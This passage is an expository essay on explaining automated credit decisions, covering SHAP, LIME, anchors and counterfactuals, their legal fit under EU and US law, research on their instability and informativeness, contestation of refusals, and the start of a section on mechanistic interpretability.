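M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others vary. The factorials give the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. So φᵢ is the change in the expected score when someone learns the value of feature i, averaged over all the orders in which they could learn the features.

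For model A there are only two orders. Someone who knows nothing about the applicant expects the mean score, 0.4. When they learn that her income is low, they expect 0.2, the average of 0.1 and 0.3, so income contributes −0.2. When they then learn that her debt is high, they expect 0.1, so debt contributes −0.1. In the other order, debt contributes −0.2 and income −0.1. Each feature's average contribution is therefore −0.15, and 0.4 − 0.15 − 0.15 gives her score of 0.1.

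Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of attributing an output to features has all three of these properties: the numbers add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. These are sensible requirements for dividing up a total, but numbers that meet them don't necessarily predict how the output would change if a feature changed. If the applicant raised her income and kept her debt, her score would rise by 0.2, not 0.15, and the lender would still refuse her.

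SHAP fills a gap in American credit law. For a scorecard that just adds up points, it gives the comparison with the average applicant that the commentary on Regulation B suggests, and it extends that comparison to models whose features interact. The lender still chooses the comparison group, and this choice affects the attributions. In model A, both attributions change from −0.15 to −0.40 if the comparison group includes only approved applicants, who all score 0.9.

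Calculating Shapley values exactly requires every set of features, and 17 features form 131,072 sets. KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate the values, therefore uses a sample of the sets. In practice, it also tends to treat features as independent, so it may combine one person's age with another's credit history and have the model score a 20-year-old who has been borrowing for 25 years.

### Rules and near misses

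*Anchors*, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, replaces LIME's numbers with short rules. An anchor is a condition under which the model will very probably make the same decision, whatever the other features are. The program proposes a condition, samples altered files that satisfy it, and measures how often the model repeats its decision. It adds conditions until that share passes a threshold such as 95%. For the applicant in model A, "income is low" is a perfect anchor, because everyone with a low income fails. "Debt is high" is also a perfect anchor, so a lender could truthfully send her either. In a user study, anchors helped people predict a model's decisions on cases they had not seen.

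To find a counterfactual explanation, a program searches for the smallest change to the file that would reverse the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, treated this search as a minimisation problem. The program looks for the altered file x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real file, y′ is the score the applicant needed, and d is the distance between the two files. A larger λ forces the output closer to y′. The distance measure determines what counts as a small change, for example whether an extra €5,000 of income is "nearer" than one fewer late payment.

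For the applicant in model A, the nearest passing file has a high income and low debt. From this she learns that fixing one problem is not enough, which she could not tell from the two values of −0.15. If the pass mark were 0.25, either change alone would be enough, and she would have two equally near counterfactuals. Because there can be more than one, the program DiCE returns several different counterfactuals. Another program, LORE, gives one rule for the actual decision and one for the opposite decision.

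Each method suits a different kind of legal duty.

| Method | What it provides | Duty it could serve | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global surrogate | A small model that imitates the opaque one | General logic under the GDPR; information for deployers under the AI Act | Whether the imitation is right about this applicant |
| LIME or SHAP | A number for each feature | Principal reasons under Regulation B and Colorado's draft rules | Which change would reverse the decision |
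| Anchor | A condition that nearly guarantees the decision | Explanation of a result under the GDPR; human oversight under the AI Act | Other conditions that would also be enough |
| Counterfactual | The nearest file with a different decision | The simple explanation that the Court of Justice suggested in CK's case | Why the rule exists and whether it is fair |

American credit law is the easiest to satisfy because a notice names factors but need not give amounts. The GDPR probably requires at least two of these methods together, since the Court wanted both the mechanism and the result explained.

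### What lawyers thought of the explanations

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts whether such explanations would satisfy the GDPR. They approached about thirty people, nine of whom completed a questionnaire, and held six interviews. The experts played a bank's in-house legal adviser. The bank used a random forest that refused customers with a risk score of 0.5 or more. The model was trained on German credit data and was 81.5% accurate. Every expert saw a global SHAP chart and two of three local explanations (SHAP, DiCE and LORE), for one customer the model had correctly classed as high-risk and one it had misclassified.

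The experts found most of the explanations hard to follow and lacking in information. They thought the global SHAP chart was the least useful because it contained nothing about the individual customer. One suspected that it would mislead people about the effect of moving money between accounts. They were split on whether local SHAP would help a customer contest the refusal. A small majority thought DiCE would, but they did not think it would help her check that the decision was lawful and fair. Opinions of LORE ranged from "hardly helpful" to "fairly intelligible". Several experts wanted plain text instead of charts.

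Their answers were not noticeably different whether the model had been right or wrong about the customer. This is a little worrying, because a good explanation of a mistaken refusal should help a lawyer notice the mistake.

The sample is too small to rank the methods, and only four experts judged LORE. State and colleagues designed the study while the AI Act was still a draft, before the Court of Justice had endorsed anything like a counterfactual. But the participants specialized in this area of law, and if they struggled with a SHAP chart, the average borrower will probably do worse.

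### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, compared ten explanation methods on paper. They rated each from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether it names only features that mattered and whether similar cases get similar explanations. A legal expert among them decided which properties each article of the AI Act requires. They combined the ratings into a score between 0 and 1, counting mandatory properties fully and optional or partial ones less.

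SHAP scored highest throughout. For Article 86, which covers explanations to affected people, it scored 0.80, compared with 0.68 for anchors and 0.67 for a rule-based variant of SHAP. It scored 0.84 for Articles 13 and 14, and 0.76 for the technical documentation that Article 11 requires. LIME had the lowest possible marks for stability and resistance to manipulation, and the same formula gives it 0.40 for Article 86.

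These figures are less precise than they look. ChatGPT drafted the marks, and Sovrano and colleagues revised every one after reading the literature. They say that the marks are meaningful only relative to the other methods compared and that a high score does not prove compliance. The scale is also generous, because dividing marks by five gives a method 0.2 for a property it lacks altogether.

They found that the ranking held when the legal weights changed by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the marks themselves, which involve most of the judgement. If SHAP lost one mark on each of the four faithfulness and robustness properties that count for Article 86, its score would fall to 0.67, just below that of anchors. Its top marks for faithfulness also depend on exact Shapley values, which a company with a large model may have to approximate.

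### The same decision, different reasons

LIME and SHAP often disagree. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a credit model from five smaller models and trained it on public data about 32,581 loan applications. They ranked the model's 17 inputs by average importance under each method. The top-ten lists shared eight inputs, but in a different order, and the top-three lists shared only one. LIME's most important input, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

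Even two versions of SHAP can produce different explanations. In a credit case study in *XALIGN* (2026), LIME and a version of SHAP made for decision trees both gave several middle and older age groups negative contributions, while KernelSHAP gave most of those groups contributions close to zero. Such differences matter for an adverse action notice, which normally lists up to four reasons. A lender that switched explanation methods could send the same applicant a different list, even if the model and her file stayed the same.

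Averaging the methods' results does not solve this. Pratama and Tseng tried it and concluded that the combined ranking reflected how they had rescaled the numbers, not any agreement between the methods.

Explanations can also change when the decision does not. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 and kept the model fixed. Patel then grouped ages into three, five or ten bands, replaced each person's age with the midpoint of their band, and explained the predictions for the same 120 people each time. The predicted class changed for 0.8% to 5.8% of them. For 45% to 94%, the prediction stayed the same but the SHAP value for age shifted by more than nearly all the shifts that came from simply rerunning SHAP.

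Part of that movement is legitimate, since the model received a different age. The ranking of features hardly changed, and the top three typically stayed the same. So a notice that names only the main factors would probably stay the same after this kind of change, but one that told the applicant how much her age counted would not.

LIME has a more basic problem because it generates its altered files at random. In Patel's test, it was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when rerun on the same person. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) had already identified this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. LIME's own measure of fit gives little warning, since Patel found that it stayed nearly constant while the attributions changed. Both methods may be less stable on credit data, because defaults are usually much rarer than repayments, and *How Simple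 Can It Get?* (2026) cites a finding that LIME and SHAP become less stable as one outcome becomes rarer.

Pratama and Tseng also sorted applicants into five groups with similar explained cases and found that the attributions within a group varied by more than their average size. That measure exaggerates the problem when the average is close to zero. Their result for income is easier to interpret. Income pushed the predicted risk in its more common direction for only 53% of applicants, which is close to an even split. Some of this variation must come from real interaction between features, because the same income implies a different risk with a small loan than with a large one. Still, a lender could not put a general statement such as "higher income lowers your risk" in its letters and expect it to be true of each recipient.

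### Explanations that a provider can shape

A company that wants to look fair can influence these explanations in several ways. LIME and SHAP explain a model partly from its outputs on artificial files, which can look unlike any real applicant's. Patel reports that Slack and colleagues exploited this to make a biased model's explanations look harmless. Patel also cites Hwang and colleagues, who warned that the way a company groups ages or other values could make a discriminatory model appear neutral.

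A company can get the explanation it prefers without cheating, by choosing between LIME and SHAP, picking the comparison group, or deciding which of several true counterfactuals to send. State and colleagues assumed that their imaginary bank gave honest explanations, so their experts' verdicts apply to the best case. An authority that wants to rule out manipulation would have to run its own tests on the deployed model, because the explanation alone would not reveal it.

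### When no short list is enough

Some decisions have no main reason. For the typical applicant in Pratama and Tseng's study, it took six inputs to account for 80% of the total attribution. The top four covered 72.3% on average, so a notice with four reasons would leave out more than a quarter. The model had only 17 inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in their paper on LIME that users could not be expected to understand a prediction when hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to it.

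A short list can also omit the underlying reason for a denial. A past default on the applicant's credit record ranked sixteenth of 17 in this model, because the lender's internal loan grade already reflected it. A notice could truthfully give "loan grade" as the reason and never mention the default. Pratama and Tseng point out that such a notice "may be accurate about the model and still misleading about the decision".

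Producing the plain text that the legal experts wanted adds a step that can introduce errors. Pratama and Tseng gave the attributions to a language model and asked it to write two or three sentences about an applicant who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount. The model wrote that her age, income and plan to start a venture raised her risk, although the attributions for all three were negative. It left out the size of the loan, which was by far the largest factor. This was one case with a very small model of 2.7 billion parameters, so it is little evidence of how often a current model would fail. Pratama and Tseng recommend automatically checking each sentence against the numbers, which would have caught these errors.

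### Is an imperfect explanation still worth having?

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, accepts most of these criticisms, including a proof that popular attribution methods can do no better than guessing about a network's behaviour, but still defends the methods. Oh argues that a completely accurate account of a complex model would be as hard to follow as the model, so any usable account must leave things out. Scientists routinely work with simplified models, and on this view they need to know where the simplification stops being reliable and to test what it suggests.

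Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks on images of pancreas tissue. Post-hoc explanations highlighted features other than the insulin-producing cells that researchers usually emphasise, including nerve structures and nearby fat cells. Following this lead, the team measured the tissue directly, without relying on the network, and found that the clusters of hormone-producing cells lay closer to fat cells in patients with diabetes.

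Oh also answers Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models. Oh replies that an interpretable model only approximates the world, so it is inconsistent to accept it and reject an explanation that approximates a model. This is a fair point about science, where the goal is to understand the disease. It is much weaker for a refused loan, where the applicant wants to know what the lender's model did. The points on a crude scorecard are the actual reasons for the refusal, even if the scorecard is wrong about who will repay, whereas a crude explanation of a network may be wrong about the reasons as well. Oh limits the defence to scientific uses and sets aside questions of obligation.

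Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that post-hoc explanations can't support a challenge to a decision at all. In Leonelli's view, someone who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation that has no formal relationship to the model. This claim is too strong, because exact Shapley values follow from the model's outputs by a fixed formula, and a counterfactual directly shows what the model does with a particular file. The objection works better against a surrogate tree, which can be wrong about the applicant who receives it.

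*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) offers a more useful standard by comparing simplified explanations to Newtonian physics, which engineers can rely on because they know where it fails. An expert who has tested an approximation can use it safely within its limits, but a customer who isn't told those limits may be misled. Companies rarely disclose limits such as the width of LIME's neighbourhood, and borrowers won't ask for them.

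A lender is better placed than Klein's team to do this testing, because it can rerun its model whenever it likes. If its letter says that lower debt would have led to approval, an employee can lower the debt in the file and see whether the decision changes. In model A, the score would reach only 0.3 and the decision would not change, so the lender could correct the letter before posting it.

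## What can be concluded from the explanation of one decision?

A lender can check the explanation in its refusal letter by rerunning the model, but the applicant has only the letter. Even if every statement in it is true, she may be unable to work out how the lender would treat a slightly different application, or whether it should have refused hers.

### Two models, one explanation

Model A, the earlier two-feature example, gave an applicant with low income and high debt a score of 0.1, and each feature had a SHAP value of −0.15. Model B uses the same features but scores the other three kinds of applicant differently.

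| | High debt | Low debt |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| High income | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The four kinds are again equally common, so the mean score is 0.4, as it is for model A. Someone who learns that the applicant's income is low expects a score of 0.25, the average of 0.1 and 0.4, which is 0.15 less than the mean. When they then learn that her debt is high, they expect 0.1, another 0.15 less. Learning about the debt first gives the same numbers, so the applicant receives the same score and the same SHAP values from both models.

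Suppose the lender now approves anyone who scores at least 0.35. Under model B, either a higher income or a lower debt alone would get her the loan, because each would raise her score to 0.4. Under model A, each would raise it only to 0.3, so she would need both. She may have the savings to pay off her debt, but she can't tell from the letter whether doing so would get her the loan.

Many other models are also consistent with the letter. She gets the same score and SHAP values from any model that scores both middle groups at a and people with a high income and low debt at 1.5 − 2a. If a is 0.7, one improvement would raise her score to 0.7, but both together would return it to 0.1. No lender would want such a model, but the explanation doesn't rule it out. A counterfactual explanation would at least distinguish model A from model B at this cutoff, because the nearest passing file differs from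 hers in two features under A and in only one under B.

### What it takes to rule something out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, built a general theory of this problem. They start with a class F of all the models that the applicant considers possible, given what she already knows about the lender's model. Her score and her explanation then narrow the class in two steps:

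- F_predict contains the models in F that give her file the score she received.
- F_explain contains the models in F_predict that also produce the explanation she received.

Models A and B are both in F_explain. An explanation is non-trivial if F_explain is smaller than F_predict, so that she can rule out at least one model. A letter that explained her score of 0.1 by repeating it would be perfectly faithful but trivial.

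Ruling out one model may be worth nothing, so Günther and colleagues also define a stricter test. Draw a group S of n other people at random, and consider every pattern of scores that the models in each set could give them. The explanation is informative if

Pr( F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S ) > 0

where F|S means the score patterns that models in F can produce on the group S. In words, there must be some chance of drawing a group for which the explanation excludes a pattern that was possible before. If an explanation is uninformative, the lender's model could still treat any such group in every way that it could have treated them before she opened the letter.

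Gradient explanations show the difference between the two tests. A gradient lists how fast the score changes as each feature moves slightly from its current value. A decision tree's score changes only at its splits, so almost everyone receives a row of zeros. An applicant who gets the zeros can rule out trees that split exactly at her income, which makes the explanation non-trivial. But a tree that splits a cent away from her income can give everyone else in the group the same scores as a tree she ruled out, so the explanation is uninformative.

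An explanation can pass the stricter test and still be of little use. If the applicant knows that the lender's model is a table with four cells, and knows her own score, three scores remain unknown. The SHAP values reduce these to one unknown, a, so they are informative, but she still doesn't know whether to pay off her debt. Günther and colleagues therefore treat informativeness as a minimum requirement.

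### Which explanations pass

Whether a method passes depends mainly on how complicated the model could be. In the table, a limit on steepness means a fixed cap on how fast the score can change (Lipschitz continuity), and a limit on curvature means a fixed cap on how fast the slope can change.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
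| Gradient | Any smooth function, even with a limit on steepness; any polynomial | Limited in both steepness and curvature; a polynomial with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | A tree of any depth; a sum of one such tree per feature | A tree up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor that holds less than 100% of the time | A tree of any depth | A tree up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor that always holds | – | A tree of any depth |
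| Counterfactual: some file with the other decision | A tree of any depth; any continuous function | A tree up to a fixed depth; limited in steepness, if the lender also reports the counterfactual's score |
| Counterfactual: the nearest such file, guaranteed | – | A tree of any depth; any continuous function |

The proof for SHAP and deep trees shows how little we can infer about a model from one applicant's SHAP values. SHAP combines her feature values with other people's, so her SHAP values depend only on the model's mean score and its scores for files that share at least one exact value with hers. If the features are continuous, a person drawn at random has no chance of sharing a value with her.

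We can change the lender's real tree to give any group of other people any scores the model might have given them. We draw a box around each person's file, small enough to exclude every file that shares a value with the applicant's, and replace the score inside the box with the one chosen for that person. This shifts the mean a little, so we adjust the score in another region, well away from the boxes and the shared values, until the mean returns to its original value.

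The resulting deeper tree gives the applicant the same score and SHAP values, and gives everyone in the group the chosen scores. Her explanation therefore did not rule out any scores for the group. A limit on depth blocks this construction, because a tree with K levels of questions has at most 2^K endpoints, so it eventually cannot create enough boxes.

The proof assumes continuous features, so it doesn't carry over to a model that uses only features with a few possible values. Credit files contain many of these, such as the number of late payments, and thousands of people share the same values. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for models that give one score to each cell of a fixed grid, provided that people can fall into every cell. In a version where two features always move together, SHAP becomes uninformative again, because it then depends on the model's scores for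 combinations that no real person has.

The result for sums of trees is more surprising. An additive model adds up a separate curve for each feature, and SHAP reports exactly how far each curve lies above or below its average at the applicant's value. That is as accurate as an attribution can be, but if the curves may jump anywhere, it tells her nothing about the income curve's height at an income €10 higher than hers.

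For European law, the results on counterfactuals matter most, because the Court of Justice suggested this kind of explanation in CK's case. A guarantee that the counterfactual is the nearest file that would have passed is valuable, because it means the model refuses everyone closer to the applicant. But most programs search by trial and error and return a file that is close but may not be the nearest. A program that tries one feature at a time and reports the smallest change that works doesn't provide the guarantee either.

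Still, the definition undervalues an ordinary counterfactual. A random group will almost never contain the exact file the counterfactual describes, so knowing the decision on that file has no value under the definition, even though it may be the one file the applicant cares about. However, she won't match that file exactly. By the time she has paid off €2,000, she will be some months older and her income will have changed, and if the model is irregular enough, either change could lead to a refusal. A lender could remove that risk by promising to honour the counterfactual for a year.

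### How far the theorems reach

These worst-case results concern what an applicant can exclude with certainty when the model could be anything in a very large class. Training may seldom produce a model with exceptions as small and as awkwardly placed as the boxes in the proof. Someone who considers such exceptions unlikely can still learn something from SHAP, though Günther and colleagues leave this kind of probabilistic learning to future research. But small exceptions can also occur in practice. They plot the decisions of a random forest in which the favourable area around a counterfactual is so small that a slight move in almost any direction reverses the decision.

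Collecting more explanations doesn't overcome the negative results, because the same constructions work for any finite number of explanations. The one exception is overlapping anchors, which can combine into one that always holds. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) had argued in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that these methods cannot achieve the law's transparency aims when the company and the applicant have opposing interests. The theorems apply even to a company that calculates everything exactly and has no wish to mislead. But they cover only tabular data, such as a credit file, and Günther and colleagues make no claim about text or language models. They also think that uninformative explanations can be good enough for finding bugs or exploring data, where a wrong guess does little harm.

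The class F represents what the recipient knows, so the same explanation can be informative to one person but not to another. The lender's engineers know that their tree has only four levels, but the applicant does not. If the lender told her, the SHAP values in her letter would become informative even though the numbers stayed the same.

A lender can also add information about how stable the explanation is. Suppose a gradient explanation gives a slope of 0.02 for each €1,000 of income. By itself, this holds only for vanishingly small changes. The lender could add that, for incomes within €10,000 of hers, the slope changes by at most 0.001 per €1,000. The following bound then applies:

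| f(x) − f(x₀) − slope × (x − x₀) | ≤ ½ × 0.001 × (x − x₀)²

An extra €5,000 must therefore raise her score by 0.1, give or take 0.0125. If she scored 0.30 and needed 0.35, she can be sure that the extra income would have been enough, other things being equal. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient with this supplement is informative for any model with continuous slopes and a limit on steepness. The result doesn't help with trees or forests, whose slopes are zero almost everywhere, and it doesn't show how a lender would establish the limit of 0.001 for a large network. An adviser or a regulator could use the figure, though few applicants could do so themselves.

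Stability can also conflict with usefulness. Fokkema et al. (2023) proved that no single attribution method can always both give similar people similar explanations (robustness) and point each person towards a change that would help (recourse sensitivity). For example, if a lender approves only very short and very long loans, two applicants who want loans of nearly the same middling length may need opposite advice, because one is slightly closer to the short end and the other to the long end. A method that helps both must give them very different explanations, so it isn't robust. One way around the problem is to give people several attributions at once.

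### Does an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

People who are refused a loan may accept the decision and want to know what to change before applying again (recourse), or they may think the lender misjudged them and want the decision reversed (contestation). *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that researchers have developed recourse thoroughly but neglected contestation, partly because nobody had defined precisely what makes a decision wrong.

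They offer two definitions, both based on the decision-maker's own aims. A decision is normatively correct if it matches the fact that the decision-maker wants to know, such as whether this applicant would repay. It is epistemically correct if it follows from the true probability of that fact, given the applicant's features, and from the risk that the decision-maker has chosen to accept:

approve if Pr(repays | features) > τ

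Suppose a lender approves only applicants whose estimated probability of repaying is above 90%. It refuses one applicant because its model estimates 85%, but 95% of people with her features repay. The refusal is epistemically wrong. If she was about to lose her job and would have defaulted, it is still normatively correct, by luck. Neither definition covers whether the lender's aims or its 90% threshold are justified, and Freiesleben and colleagues set aside objections about discrimination. A refusal could therefore be correct in both senses and still be unlawful.

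Selbst and Barocas suggested that people could find errors by comparing an explanation with their own sense of what is reasonable. One example comes from a decision tree that Freiesleben and colleagues trained on 800 German credit records without limiting its depth. The tree refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. This breaks two sensible rules, that lenders should treat nearly identical people alike and that asking for more money shouldn't improve anyone's chances.

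Either the refusal at 1,344 or the hypothetical approval at 1,382 is clearly wrong, but it could be either one. The lender could be consistent by refusing both. The applicant has excellent recourse, since she only needs to ask for 38 more, but she has not shown that she deserved the loan. The example is also extreme. Freiesleben and colleagues chose the refused applicant with the nearest counterfactual, and the tree was right in only 68% of the test cases, when approving everyone would have been right in 70%.

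Their first theorem generalises the point. If a counterfactual lies within a given distance of the applicant, and the two files deserve the same decision, then the model makes a wrong decision somewhere within that distance, though not necessarily about her. Suppose a single feature equals a person's true chance of repaying, the cutoff for approval is 0.5, and the model doubles the chance for everyone below 0.5. An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is correctly refused. Her counterfactual at 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52 and is wrongly approved, but correcting that error wouldn't get her a loan.

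With LIME, she can conclude even less. Suppose LIME gives a feature a negative weight when, by common sense, more of it should help. If LIME's linear model fits closely enough, at least one of the model's probability estimates nearby must be wrong. But a wrong probability doesn't have to produce a wrong decision. For example, suppose the same model's estimate falls from 1 back towards 0 as the feature rises above 0.5. For people between 0.5 and 0.7, the slope now has the wrong sign and nearly every estimate is wrong, yet the model correctly approves all of them.

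The third combination pairs an anchor with a rule about what should be sufficient for approval, and the argument for it has a gap. The theorem is about an applicant the rule covers, but it concludes only that there is an error somewhere nearby. If the rule is correct, refusing that applicant is epistemically wrong by definition. The counterexample meant to show otherwise uses someone just outside the rule's range. The general conclusion still holds, but for a different reason. An applicant with a correct and sufficient rule could win her case by pointing to the rule and the refusal, so she wouldn't need the anchor. Such rules are also rare, since even a high salary may not be sufficient if the applicant has debts.

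Leonelli rejected post-hoc explanations as grounds for a challenge because they only approximate the model. The argument about nearby errors is stronger because it applies even when the explanation is exact. An explanation describes what the model does, but an applicant who wants to prove a mistake also needs evidence of what the model should have done.

### Evidence that could overturn a refusal

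Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that a decision-maker should find persuasive by its own standards. The simplest is evidence that the data was wrong. A lender's file may list an old job, count a debt twice, or include a court judgment against someone with the same name. Suppose model A refuses a woman with a high income because her file includes another person's debts. She scores 0.3, below the cutoff of 0.5. She proves the error, the lender reruns the model with the correct debt, and she scores 0.9. If the lender still refused her, it would have to argue that its own model was unreliable.

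This is the most promising kind of evidence against an opaque model because nobody has to understand the model to use it. The applicant needs to see the data the lender used and find out what the model outputs for the corrected values. Freiesleben and colleagues call the ability to test corrected values "what-if" access and would limit it to a small set of relevant inputs. They acknowledge that it could expose proprietary information, because an outsider could reconstruct much of the model with enough queries.

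Another kind of evidence is disagreement among equally good models. A lender can usually train many models that perform about equally well overall but differ on individual cases. Suppose it trains 100 that it has no reason to rank, of which 60 would refuse an applicant and 40 would approve her. If approval is correct, 60 models are wrong about her, and if refusal is correct, 40 are. So at least 40% are wrong whatever the truth is:

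Pr(a randomly chosen model is wrong about her) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

The bound is correct, but it applies to a model drawn at random, before anyone knows its decision. The lender's model has refused the applicant, so it is one of the 60, and those 60 are either all right or all wrong. The split shows that her result depended on an arbitrary choice between models, which is a good reason for a person to look at her file again. It isn't much of a reason to reverse the refusal automatically, because the same logic would let the lender withdraw a loan from someone whom 60 models approve and 40 refuse.

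How much disagreement the lender finds also depends on how it looks. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, call the smaller of the two shares the conflict ratio, which runs from 0 to 0.5. They tested ways of estimating it on artificial data in which half the cases were coin flips by design. When they trained 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 records, the trees mostly agreed with one another, so the estimate missed much of the conflict. Training 200 trees, each on a different random draw of 800 records, gave a much more accurate estimate. Trees that predicted employment from American survey data showed the same pattern.

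A lender could therefore estimate the ratio with little computation for small models, but it could also make the conflict look small by never varying the training data. Comparing models whose accuracy differs too much can make the conflict look larger than it is. Frohnapfel and colleagues counted models as comparable if their accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best model's, which was about 78% for the survey data. A lender would have a strong reason to prefer a model with 78% accuracy to one with 68%, so disagreement between the two is not evidence that the choice was arbitrary.

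The last kind of evidence is a fact that was not in the model's input. A student accused of cheating on the basis of a detection program's output can show the professor her handwritten notes and the version history of her essay. A borrower who was refused a loan might have a signed contract for a better job. The refusal may be epistemically correct given the features in the file and still be wrong once the contract is included. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that people should base beliefs on all the available evidence, and offer a proof that ideal predictions with more features never lead to more wrong decisions on average.

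As stated, this theorem holds only for a cutoff of 50%. Suppose a lender requires a repayment probability above 90% and has 100 applicants, 91 of whom would repay. If it knows nothing else about them, it approves everyone and makes nine mistakes. It then learns a fact that separates 50 people who will all repay from 50 of whom 41 will. It refuses the second group, because 82% is below its cutoff, so it now makes 41 mistakes by turning away people who would have repaid.

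The principle that more evidence helps the lender can still be defended. A lender that insists on a 90% chance of repayment in effect treats one default as nine times as bad as one lost good customer. By that measure, the extra evidence cuts its losses from 81 to 41. A harder problem is that applicants will volunteer only the facts that favour them, whereas the theorem assumes that the lender has the same extra information about everyone. The lender's model also can't weigh a fact it wasn't built to use, so a person has to judge how much weight to give a job contract or a version history.

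### Does EU law already provide this evidence?

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that Europeans arguably have rights to all of this under the GDPR, and that the usual explanations don't satisfy the right to contest a decision. The law's purpose supports them, because the Court of Justice of the European Union based the right to an explanation partly on people's need to contest decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Edwards and Veale's warning that even an accurate attribution isn't meaningful if its recipient can't use it to contest, correct or object. But this purpose doesn't by itself establish a right to particular documents, and the argument is much stronger for some of the evidence than for the rest.

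Legal support is strongest for correcting wrong data. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a copy of the personal data that a company processes about them, and Article 16 lets them have inaccurate data corrected. There is less support for letting applicants ask what-if questions. A counterfactual of the kind that the Court suggested in CK's case would answer one or two such questions, but the company would choose them. The judgment does not require a lender to let applicants put their own questions to the model. Requiring a lender to rerun the model once an applicant has corrected her file would be a modest extension of the law, though.

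Applicants can raise neglected facts by using their right under Article 22(3) to give their point of view to a person. For example, an applicant can submit her job contract, and someone has to consider it. The article doesn't say how much weight that person must give the contract, and it doesn't help people whose refusal wasn't fully automated.

The claim is weakest for disagreement among models. Freiesleben and colleagues read the right to an explanation as including the uncertainty in a person's own case, and they cite the non-binding recital 71, under which companies should minimise the risk of errors. But the passage of the CK judgment quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* concerns "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. A lender could reply that it never applied the other 99 models to anyone and, for most decisions, never trained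 them.

Frohnapfel and colleagues find a better basis in the AI Act, whose rules on technical documentation and on instructions for deployers both mention a system's accuracy or performance for "specific persons". They propose measuring this with conflict ratios. Kristof Meding is an author of both papers, so this is not independent support for the legal argument. The Act's full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could plausibly comply by reporting accuracy only for groups, such as men and women or different age groups.

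Even on the more generous reading, the information would go to the authorities and the bank that uses the system, not to the person refused credit. The duties also don't apply to credit until December 2027. Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that the Act doesn't now require deployers to check the conflict for each person. A bank could still do this, and send files with a high conflict ratio to a loan officer before it refuses anyone.

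## Can the inside of a neural network be read well enough to give reasons?

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches are ways to study a model from the outside. A lender that owns its network can also look inside, because it has every weight and can record each neuron's activity while the network processes an application. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to use this information to explain how a network computes its output in terms a person can understand.

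A successful account would come close to describing the procedure "actually applied" to CK's data, which is what the Court of Justice of the European Union asked for in her case. Most of the research so far concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots, which process text in short pieces called tokens and predict the next one. Its results therefore carry over only partly to a network that scores loans.

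### Why the weights are not reasons

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how many of a network's weights anyone could describe at all. They set one weight to zero and found the passages of text where the network's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and proposed up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "near a verb of speaking". For each rule, they switched the weight back on only in the places that the rule picked out, and measured the share R of the lost performance that returned. They then did the same for all the other places:

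score = min( R in the described places, 1 − R everywhere else )

A rule passed if it scored at least 0.75 and covered no more than half the text. The coverage limit excluded trivial rules such as "everywhere", which would otherwise have passed.

| Network | Weights with a passing rule, on the text used to write it | Weights whose rule held up on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Few connections, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
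| Few connections, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, trained on general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

For the ordinary networks, most rules that seemed to work failed on new text. Even a rule that works on new text only describes when a weight matters, which is far from explaining a decision.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) describes superposition as a central obstacle to reading a network. In superposition, a network represents more things than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in representing several of them. Suppose a small network has two neurons and represents late payments as the activity pattern (1, 0), unstable income as (0, 1), and heavy borrowing as (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron is active for both late payments and heavy borrowing,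 so nobody can name it after either.

### Recovering the internal features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to untangle these patterns. It takes the activity h of one layer and rebuilds it as a sum of a few patterns from a long list:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₖdₖ

Each d is an internal feature, a recurring pattern of activity, as distinct from an input feature such as income. Each a is the strength of that pattern in the present case, and most of them are zero. In a common version, training minimises

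‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ)

where ĥ is the rebuilt activity and λ sets the penalty for using many patterns at once.

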